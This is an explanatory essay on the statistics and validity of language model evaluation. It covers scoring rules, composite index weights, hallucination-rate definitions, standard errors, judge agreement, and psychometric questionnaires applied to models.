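Researchers can compute 1,023 different sum scores from a ten-item questionnaire, depending on which items they include. This illustrates how much freedom they still have after collecting the data, but not that anyone exploited it. The count is also a poor guide to how much a result could change, because many of the scores are nearly the same. For instance, a sum of nine items usually correlates closely with the sum of all ten. Flake and Fried point out that the flexibility exists whatever a researcher intends, and that some researchers simply take wrong turns in what Gelman and Loken called a "garden of forking paths".

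Finding out whether researchers use this freedom requires comparing their plans with their reports. Flake and Fried cite a comparison of 89,204 registered studies, which found that researchers had changed the main outcome of nearly a third after registration. The comparison doesn't establish a motive, since a change can have a good reason. If a model's developer filed no plan, outsiders see only the published score and can't tell how many others the developer calculated. They can still work out how much each scoring decision could have changed the score.

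### From an answer to a mark

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks language models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A grading model sorts the answers into four classes, and the score for each class depends on the metric.

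| Answer | Class | Exact match | Half credit for partial answers | Penalty for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | Partially correct | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "I'm not certain" | Not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jackson and colleagues use the rule in the last column for their main score. Under exact match, a rounded answer, a false answer and no answer all score zero. That is acceptable if the benchmark is meant to measure precise recall, but not if it is meant to measure how far a user can rely on what the model writes.

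Exact match is still the usual way to score answers. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used nothing else. Partial-credit metrics appeared in 20.9%, language model judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. These figures end in 2024, and the mix may have changed since. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* covers the nine benchmarks that the firm combined into its Intelligence Index in late 2026. Language models help mark five of them, which together carry 60% of the weight.

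An answer to a long task can meet some requirements and miss others, so benchmark developers must also decide how to score partial success. GDP.pdf, one of the nine benchmarks, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts that meet every criterion ("all-pass") as the main result and the average share of criteria met ("mean pass") as a secondary one. If a model met each criterion with probability .95, independently of the others, its mean pass would be 95%, but its all-pass on tasks with 13 criteria would be .95<sup>13</sup>, or 51%. At .90 per criterion, the two figures would be 90% and 25%. Real failures tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes the all-pass figure higher than in this calculation.

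Which figure is appropriate depends on how the output will be used. All-pass suits a legal filing that a court will reject if one section is missing, while mean pass suits a first draft that someone will revise anyway. A reader who doesn't know the scoring rule could judge the same model mediocre from "51%" or excellent from "95%".

### Blank answers and dropped items

Psychologists have to decide how to score a question that a participant skips, and evaluators face the same problem when a model can't process part of a test. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, includes 272 that come with an image. Artificial Analysis sends only the text of these questions to models that can't accept images, and still scores those models on all 1,000. A model that correctly answers half of the other 728 questions and none of the 272 scores 36.4%, while an equally knowledgeable model that can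 read images might score 50%. The gap can help someone choose a product, but it doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge.

Evaluators also remove items that have become too easy. The index uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The removal can't change the order of those seven models, because each loses the same 30 correct answers. But it widens the gaps between them, since each problem now counts for 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.4.

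The order can change for models outside that group. Suppose one of the seven models solves all 30 easy problems and 18 of the 40 hard ones, while a newcomer solves 20 of each. The first model leads 69% to 57% on the full set but trails 45% to 50% on the hard subset. A reversal this large is unlikely because good models seldom fail that many easy problems, but a short list of hard problems can still hide unreliability on ordinary ones.

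Flake and Fried recommend deciding on a rule for dropping items before seeing the data. An evaluator who wants to keep a benchmark difficult can't know in advance which items it will drop, but can announce the rule, such as removing any item that a stated number of models solve every time. Artificial Analysis (2026) did disclose what it changed when it launched the new index in October. It removed three benchmarks and deleted, replaced or rewrote questions in AA-Omniscience. Readers can therefore see that scores from before and after the change measure somewhat different things.

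### Averages and weights

Averaging over all questions gives more weight to subjects that happen to have more questions. In the earlier example with MMLU's law and chemistry questions, model A ranked first when we averaged over all questions, but model B ranked first when we averaged the two subject scores.

The point at which the order flips is easy to find. A is 10 points ahead in law (80% to 70%) and 40 points behind in chemistry (40% to 80%), so with a weight of *w* on law, A leads only if

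10*w* > 40(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must exceed 80%. MMLU's 1,763 law and 303 chemistry questions give law a weight of 85.3%. If the benchmark's developers had written just under a third fewer law questions, B would have come first with the same accuracy in each subject. Equal weights for subjects aren't neutral either. Dividing law into two subjects would raise its share from a half to two thirds.

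The Intelligence Index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. These weights don't fully determine how much each benchmark affects the ranking, because a benchmark on which all models score about the same hardly affects it. How scores are scaled also matters. One of the knowledge-work benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, yields an Elo rating, a number calculated mainly from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and gives it a weight of 15%. A lead of 200 Elo points is therefore worth 1.5 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 3 points, as would doubling the weight.

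Someone has to make these choices, and publishing them lets readers with other priorities recalculate the ranking. But a reader who accepts the headline number also accepts that coding makes up a quarter of "intelligence", a share that no theory of intelligence is likely to justify.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

A metric's name can mislead as easily as a benchmark's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, measured on AA-Omniscience. Many readers would take this to mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Jackson and colleagues define the rate differently:

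H = i / (p + i + a)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered incorrectly.

To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, a reader has to multiply by the share it didn't get right:

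E = (1 − accuracy) × H

With a hallucination rate of 59%, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly answers 5.9% of all questions wrongly, and one that answers 60% correctly answers 23.6% wrongly. A model with a lower rate can still make more errors. A third model that answered 60% of questions correctly and had a rate of 30% would answer 12% of all questions wrongly, about twice the first model's share, though its hallucination rate is about half as high.

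The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and declines the other 200, for a rate of 50%. After training on more text, it correctly answers 100 of the questions it used to decline. It still makes 200 errors, but there are now only 300 questions it doesn't answer correctly, so the rate rises to 67%.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as the tendency to guess when a model doesn't know the answer, but the grades don't quite measure that. A lucky guess is graded as correct and drops out of the formula, while a false claim the model learned from its training text counts as a guess. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer only if confident, so the rate partly reflects how well models follow it. The formula is useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, and a plainer name, such as "wrong answers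 per question missed", would prevent most of the confusion.

For their main score, Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and divide by the number of questions. This is closer to what a user experiences, provided that a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. In medicine, the penalty for a wrong answer should probably be larger. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, oddly, a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

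The Intelligence Index has a similar quirk because it gives 10% of its weight to accuracy and 5% to the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%. A model that never answered would get 5 index points. In 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which would give it slightly less under these weights (3.9 + 0.95 = 4.85 points). Comparing that 81% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models now guess less, because the benchmark has since halved in size and lost its easiest questions. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

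### How precise is one score?

Of the articles in their review, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The simplest estimate is the standard error, which indicates how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 80% of 500 items correctly (*p* = .80, *n* = 500), the standard error is √(.16/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.5 points, to either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

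The calculation assumes that the items are independent random draws from a larger pool, that each is marked either right or wrong, and that the marks are correct. It also needs a fairly large sample and a score that isn't close to 0% or 100%. A model that solved all 500 items would have a standard error of zero, even though it could fail the next one. Since few benchmark authors draw their items at random, the interval usually describes other items written or collected in the same way. It doesn't account for contamination or a badly chosen construct.

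Answers are often not independent. Several questions may concern the same passage, or an evaluator may run each item many times. If someone runs 500 items ten times each and treats the results as 5,000 separate answers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 1.8. But if the model always answers a given item the same way, the extra runs add no information, and the reported error is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites work by Miller showing that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. Evaluators can correct the error by treating all answers to one item, or all questions about one passage, as a cluster.

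Weighting also affects precision. For model A in the MMLU example, the standard error is about 1 point when the evaluator averages over questions and 1.5 points when the two subjects count equally, because half the score then depends on only 303 chemistry questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this uncertainty:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

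Data variance exists because some questions are harder for a model than others, so a different set of questions would give a different score. Prediction variance exists because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. When the model answers each question once, the simple formula accounts for both. Repeated runs on the same questions reduce only prediction variance. An evaluator can ignore data variance if only these particular questions matter. Wang gives the example of a list of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those problems.

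### Comparing two models

People who read a leaderboard mostly want to know whether one model is better than another. If both models answered the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in drawing the items cancels out of the difference between their scores.

To use this, the evaluator subtracts one model's mark from the other's on every item and calculates the standard error of those differences. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the two formulas:

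SE<sub>unpaired</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + SE<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>)

SE<sub>paired</sub> = SD<sub>d</sub> / √n

SD<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 385, a lead of 3 points. The unpaired standard error is 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Now suppose the models differ on only 45 items, with A alone right on 30 and B alone right on 15. The paired standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 5.6. If the models instead differ on 135 items, split 75 to 60, the lead is still 3 points but the paired standard error is 2.3, and chance is again a plausible explanation. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason to publish item-level results.

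Wang works through HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, for models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference, in percentage points | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

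Pairing and averaging together make the test several times more sensitive without adding questions, because the prediction part is usually larger than the data part in paired comparisons, as Wang found across many benchmarks. Readers who don't have the item-level marks can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is on many benchmarks about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, two models near 80% on 500 items would need to differ by about 3.5 points to be told apart, compared with 5 points in an unpaired test.

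Leaderboards add another problem because they compare many models at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that a claim about which model is better needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs. By the same arithmetic as for the ten questionnaire scores, 15 independent tests of equally good models would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false winner. The true figure is somewhat lower because the pairs share models. A simple, somewhat strict correction is to divide the threshold of .05 by 15, which gives .0033.

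These numbers make small leads on a composite index hard to interpret. At the launch of the new Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis placed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. One component, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error could be as high as 6 points on the benchmark and 0.9 on the index, before counting the other eight components. It would be that high only if all three attempts at a task always had the same outcome. Still, without item-level results, a one-point lead is little reason to prefer one model over the other.

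### When models or people act as judges

A rule such as exact match always gives the same answer the same mark. A judge may not, whether the judge is a person or a model, so evaluators need to know how well judges agree. Raw agreement is a bad measure of this. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and a careless judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time while detecting nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It works like the Brennan–Prediger kappa from the benchmark review, except that chance agreement depends on how often each judge passes an answer:

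κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is again the observed agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Here both are .90, so κ is 0. If the judge had instead passed 90 tasks and still agreed on 90% of cases, P<sub>e</sub> would be .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82 and κ would be .44.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects measurements of this kind for agents. In the most detailed one, by Gurram, two people and several automatic graders marked the same outputs. The people agreed with each other at κ = .835. A program that looked for an expected piece of text reached only .049 against either person, close to chance. GPT-4o mini reached .567, and an ensemble of three language models did worse, at .432. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so stronger judges may come closer to the human level. The ensemble's result suggests that adding judges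 does not remove the need to check them against people.

Many authors don't report such a check. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The share in the whole field is uncertain because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 involved no rating, and some of the 26 score agents with a fixed program, which has no second rater to agree with. The relevant check for such a program is whether its scores are correct.

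The survey is also a small test of judges. Three language models coded the same 55 papers as Caban, who measured agreement among all four raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters agreed well on which statistic a paper reports (.834), which is printed in the paper, and much less on whether that statistic suits the design (.536), which takes judgement. The models also had to quote the sentence supporting each code, and in 8% to 10% of cases a search did not find the quoted words in the paper.

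Disagreement among judges affects scores in a predictable way. Let *s* be the true share of correct answers, *m* the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly fails, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge wrongly passes. The expected score is then

S = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If a judge fails 5% of correct answers and passes 15% of wrong ones, two models with true scores of 60% and 70% get 63% and 71%. The models stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. The order can reverse when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge still fails 5% of correct answers from both models, but passes 30% of wrong answers from a model whose style it favours and 15% from another. The favoured model's true score of 60% becomes 69%, while the other model's 65% becomes 67%.

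For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis tries to limit such favouritism with panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each check goes to one judge, and a given rubric check always goes to the same one. Dividing the checks keeps any single developer's judge from dominating, but without second opinions, nobody can tell from the verdicts alone how often the judges would disagree. If judges do favour their own developer's models, a model from a fourth company is still at a disadvantage.

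The choice of judge adds uncertainty that the usual standard error leaves out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) corrected for this by including variation from the judge model and the wording of its prompt. In applications on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items doesn't reduce this part of the uncertainty, so a larger benchmark can make evaluators more confident without making the score much more accurate. Suppose that a model scores 80%, and that switching between reasonable judges moves the score by a standard deviation of 2 points. With 500 items, the usual standard error is 1.8 points and the total is √(1.8<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup>) = 2.7. With 5,000 items, the usual standard error falls to 0.6, but the total is still 2.1.

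Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces this error and leaves less room for choosing a favourable setup. Messing estimates that pipelines designed this way reduce the range for gaming a benchmark by roughly 43%.

### How errors compound over many steps

An agent may need hundreds of steps for one task, and a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability .99 and mistakes are independent and final, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At .995 per step, it succeeds 61% of the time, so a difference of half a percentage point per step becomes 24 points on the benchmark. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it explains why two models that seem equally reliable in a short conversation can score very differently on long tasks.

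Repeated attempts can show whether failures are random. In the AA-AnalystAgent benchmark, Artificial Analysis counts a task only if the model solves it in all five attempts. A model with an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt would score .8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. A model that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others would score 80%. Both have the same average success rate, but only the second is dependable on the tasks it can do.

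Errors also accumulate in the evaluation itself. Caban divides the evaluation of agents into generating tasks, simulating users or an environment, and judging the outcome, and proposes that overall validity is at most the product of the validity at each stage. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, overall validity is at most .70 × .80 × .75 = .42. Caban cites research that found flaws at the first two stages. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. In another, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Compared with real customers, the simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

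Caban rightly calls the product a heuristic, because the three factors are different kinds of quantity (an overlap between distributions, a correlation and an agreement coefficient) and their product isn't literally a share of anything. Caban could not obtain the third factor for any of the five benchmark setups examined, so nobody has yet measured the product for a real benchmark.

Multiplying does work for the gap between two agents. Suppose that 38% of tasks pass whatever the agent does, and that two agents truly solve 50% and 60% of the rest. Their scores are 69% and 75%, so a 10-point gap has shrunk to 6.2. Now add a judge that fails 15% of successful runs and passes 5% of failed ones. The scores fall to 60% and 65%, and the gap is 10 × .62 × .80, or about 5 points. The first agent's score is now nearer to its true 50%, because the two errors partly cancel, but the gap between the agents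 is only about half its true size. An evaluator can estimate both factors with fairly little work, by running an agent that does nothing and by having people mark a sample of the judged runs.

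## What breaks down when the test-taker is a model?

The BFI-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire, was built for English-speaking adults. Its developers gave the items to a sample of these adults and checked that the answers varied together as personality theory predicts. That evidence supports using the questionnaire with other English-speaking adults but not with a language model, because the sample represents a population that doesn't include models.

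Sühr and colleagues argue that people make an "ontological error" when they read a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait. They compare the model to a robot arm wearing a heart rate monitor, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The test items may relate to the trait differently in models, or the trait may not exist in them at all. The argument covers exams as well as personality tests. A person who passes the bar exam probably also knows not to cite nonexistent court cases, but an AI system has made up cases, and a US judge sanctioned three lawyers who cited them.

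Several of Flake and Fried's six questions no longer have their usual answers when the test-taker is a model. The definition of the construct may refer to differences in how people think and feel, and the validity evidence for choosing a measure comes from people. Describing what was administered requires specifying what counts as a participant, which is obvious for people but unclear for models. Quantifying the measure with reliability coefficients or factor analyses depends on having a sample from some population. Even a questionnaire with unchanged wording is like a modified scale, because the earlier validity evidence doesn't automatically apply.

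### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they compare men with women or one country with another. They start from an equation for how a trait produces the answer to an item:

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

X<sub>i</sub> is a person's answer to item *i*, and ξ is their true level of the trait. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how much the expected answer rises per unit of the trait. The intercept α<sub>i</sub> is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, usually defined as the average trait level. The error ε<sub>i</sub> covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

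Suppose an extraversion item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 in one group. Someone in that group who is two units above average in extraversion should answer 4. If the intercept in another group is 4, an average member of that group also answers 4. A researcher who applies the first group's equation will conclude that this person is unusually extraverted.

A measure has measurement invariance when this can't happen. Sühr and colleagues give Meredith's definition from 1993:

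F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers, y is any level of the trait and g is any group. The equation means that once we know a person's trait level, learning their group does not change the answers we should expect from them.

Researchers usually test for measurement invariance in three steps, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists in its audit of models as survey respondents. Configural invariance means the same items go with the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Comparing the two groups' average scores requires scalar invariance.

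Measures often fail invariance tests between groups of people too. *GYROval* (2026) reports that an index of emancipative values lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones, and that the researcher who created it rejects strict invariance as a requirement. A failed invariance test between people and models shows that their scores can't be compared as they stand, but it doesn't prove that models lack the trait. The size and pattern of the failure then matter.

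### One item in people and in GPT-4

In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues examine one BFI-2 item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness and no other trait. They took the human loadings from the questionnaire's developers and estimated GPT-4's loadings from 100 runs of its June 2023 version.

| Trait | Loading in 470 people | Loading in 100 runs of GPT-4 |
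|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | .60 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 | −.21 |
| Extraversion | .09 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.03 | −.03 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .24 |

A loading of .3 or more is conventionally considered high, and none of GPT-4's loadings reaches .3. The square of a loading is the share of the item's variance that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in people (.60<sup>2</sup>) and about 6% in GPT-4 (.25<sup>2</sup>). In GPT-4, neuroticism explains nearly as much as open-mindedness does.

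Chance probably doesn't account for the difference. If the .25 were a simple correlation, 100 runs would give it a standard error of about .09, although loadings from this kind of analysis are less certain. A bigger problem is that the 470 people differ in personality, while the 100 runs came from one model answering the same questions and differed only through the randomness in how it picks words. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable level of open-mindedness, ξ would be the same in every run and couldn't explain any variance, so one would expect low loadings in that case too. Eighteen of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4 never changed its answer to them.

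The comparison shows that repeated runs of GPT-4 can't stand in for a human sample, and Sühr and colleagues limit their conclusion to models treated as populations. They report that invariance also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as assigning personas. Whether the item can distinguish one model from another is a separate question that takes many models to answer.

### Why a constant answer looks average

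Personality questionnaires include reverse-scored items to catch people who agree with everything. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" counts against it, so on a scale from 1 to 5 the scorer subtracts the second answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to both items scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Any constant answer averages 3 when there are equal numbers of both kinds of item. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that gives every item the same answer can therefore seem to have an ordinary human personality, and a researcher who reports only that its scores resemble people's would not notice the problem.

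Five of the 56 models tested by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did just this, giving one answer to all 300 items of a personality inventory. Most of the others showed a weaker form of the same tendency. To measure it, Meyer and colleagues add a term to the equation for an answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

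Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait level, and k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. The response bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. A higher trait level raises answers to ordinary items and lowers answers to reversed ones, while the bias shifts both in the same direction. Someone who averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones has a trait level of 4 and no bias. Someone who averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1.

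If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on ordinary items will have low averages on reversed ones, and the correlation ρ between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. The share of variance due to bias is

π<sub>b</sub> = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance in people and 84% in models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. Removing the five constant responders lowered the models' correlations but left all of them positive.

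These shares are relative, so a large one could also arise if all the models had nearly the same personality, and developers do train most models to be agreeable assistants. In that case, though, the estimated trait levels should cluster near the agreeable end, but they cluster near the midpoint. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, which showed as much bias as the typical person on two traits and about twice as much on two others. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but findings from small open models may overstate the problem in the strongest models.

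The bias also undermines coefficient alpha, which psychologists often use to defend a scale, because a constant bias raises alpha by making all the non-reversed items correlate. Across 29 personality and risk measures, Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers were more consistent on measures with fewer reversed items, and that this relationship was much stronger than in people (r = −.95, against −.41). Alpha reached .85 to .96 on measures with few or no reversed items, which a reviewer would normally accept, but fell to around zero or below on balanced measures.

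Benchmarks with correct answers are less likely to give a misleading score to a model that ignores the content of the questions. A model that always picks B on a four-option test with a balanced answer key scores about 25%, which is recognizable as chance. The risk is greater when the ideal score is in the middle of the scale. On CrowS-Pairs, a model that chose between sentences at random would get about 50, the ideal score.

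### Is the individual a model, a persona or a run?

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, while Sühr and colleagues treated each run as a separate respondent. Other researchers have a single model answer as many different people. For example, *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model one real person's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer six other questionnaires as that person, repeating this for 272 people.

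| What counts as one individual | What differs between individuals | What the results can describe |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training, size and design | Differences between models |
| A persona | The description in the prompt | How well a model imitates differences between people |
| A run | Randomness in generating text | How stable one model's answers are |

The choice can change whether a test appears to work. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of models prompted with data about the same people. Two of the four models reached configural invariance when they received only demographic details. The others reached it in some conditions only after the researchers removed items. The items removed for Qwen 3.5 Plus included four reverse-scored agreeableness items. Such items reveal response bias, so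 removing them may have hidden a difference instead of resolving it. Configural invariance is also the weakest form of measurement invariance and doesn't justify comparing average scores.

*Plausible but Not Valid* is less favourable to using models as stand-ins for people. It tested whether subscales meant to measure different things could be told apart statistically. In the human data, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales (33%) could not be told apart, compared with an average of 67% of pairs across 37 models.

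Which of these units to test depends on the purpose. A company that wants simulated customers should test personas, and one that is choosing a model should compare models. Problems start when researchers validate a test on one unit and draw conclusions about another. A persona study may show that a model imitates the differences between extraverts and introverts well, but this leaves open whether the model itself is extraverted. For most capability benchmarks, the natural unit is a model with stated settings, while for agents it is often a model together with its scaffold.

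### What population do the models come from?

Someone who wants to know whether a benchmark works for models in general needs a representative sample of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, listed about 4,500, but many of them are modified versions of a few pretrained base models, and related models tend to perform similarly. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted models' benchmark results partly from those of their relatives. On some benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions, averaging the scores of related models predicted a model's score better than a more elaborate method did.

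This matters because related models add less information than unrelated ones. If a sample of N models consists of equal families with m members each, and the correlation between members' scores is r, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 4,400 models fell into 44 families of 100, with a correlation of .5 between models in the same family, they would provide about as much information as 87 independent models. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to group models into families, but they show why thousands of leaderboard entries may support much weaker conclusions than thousands of people would.

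*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and often target known benchmarks. Early models tend to score low across benchmarks and later ones high, so scores on different benchmarks correlate when models from several years are pooled, even if they would not among models released in the same month. Companies may also release only the models that did well in internal tests. A comparable human sample would consist of large families recruited over several years while everyone studied for the test, possibly with the lowest scorers removed.

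### Why latent factors track model size

The correlations between benchmarks are the raw material for latent factor models, which explain many scores by a few unobserved capabilities. They extend the equation for a single trait to several:

x = Lf + e

For each model, x is its list of benchmark scores, f is its list of capability levels and e is the error specific to each benchmark. L contains the loading of each benchmark on each capability. The analyst supplies only the scores, and the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between benchmark scores.

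*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues mainly that model size confounds the analysis of benchmark scores. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tend to score higher on almost every benchmark. A factor that mostly reflects size can therefore reproduce many of the correlations between scores, so the software is likely to find it and the analyst is likely to call it a capability. Kearns cites an analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, whose largest factor, labelled "comprehension", had a correlation of .70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

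Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested children aged 5 to 15 together. Older children do better on everything, so the main factor would largely reflect age. The ability would still be real, because older children do reason better than younger ones. Likewise, a factor that tracks model size can be a capability that grows with size, but the analyst can't use it to explain why one model reasons better than another of the same size.

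Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly. In simplified notation:

f = w log n + u

x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters, and w is how strongly size raises each capability. The part of a model's capability that size doesn't predict is u, so it distinguishes two models of equal size. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100% or, on average, fall much below the chance level c, so Kearns replaces each score x with a version based on log[(x − c) / (1 − x)]. On a task with two options, a rise from 75% to 90% adds 1.4 to this quantity and a rise from 90% to 96% adds 1.1, so each percentage point counts for more near the ceiling.

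Kearns took data from the Open LLM Leaderboard and dropped 181 models with incomplete results, leaving 4,395 that ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each had scores on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include parsing logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and naming the shape a piece of code draws. The average correlation between subtasks was .64, and it was still .48 after removing the effect of size, so size leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

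### Does separating size from capability work?

Kearns fitted five-factor models with and without the transformation and the size term. RMSEA measures the mismatch between a statistical model and the data. Lower values are better, and values up to .10 are conventionally acceptable.

| Scores | Size included? | RMSEA | Shared variance explained by the largest factor | By the next largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
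| Raw | No | .088 | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed | No | .062 | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed | Yes | .068 | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that including model size reveals the dominant factor as an illusion, but the table doesn't support this. That factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance, had already split in two when the scores were transformed, and then adding size changed almost nothing. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three main factors in the final analysis. A better reading is that part of the dominant factor came from fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

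The evidence on fit is mixed. On the transformed scores, adding size lowered the Akaike information criterion from 222,038 to 218,743. This criterion falls as a statistical model makes the data more probable and rises by 2 points for each parameter estimated, so the five extra parameters added only 10 points and the improvement is large. But RMSEA and the other measures of absolute fit became slightly worse. That would happen if size affects some subtasks directly as well as through the five factors, for instance because only large models can keep track of a long puzzle.

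For the prediction test, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relation between those capabilities and the missing subtask to the weakest 80% of scores and used it to predict the strongest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method that extracts capabilities without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than that method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .64).

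That p-value appears to come from a test that ignores how the errors are paired by subtask. A paired test on the published errors gives about .18, which still isn't significant. One subtask, about working out when a person was free, accounts for roughly 70% of the total advantage. The experiment does clearly show that scores on other subtasks predict the score on a new one much better than model size does.

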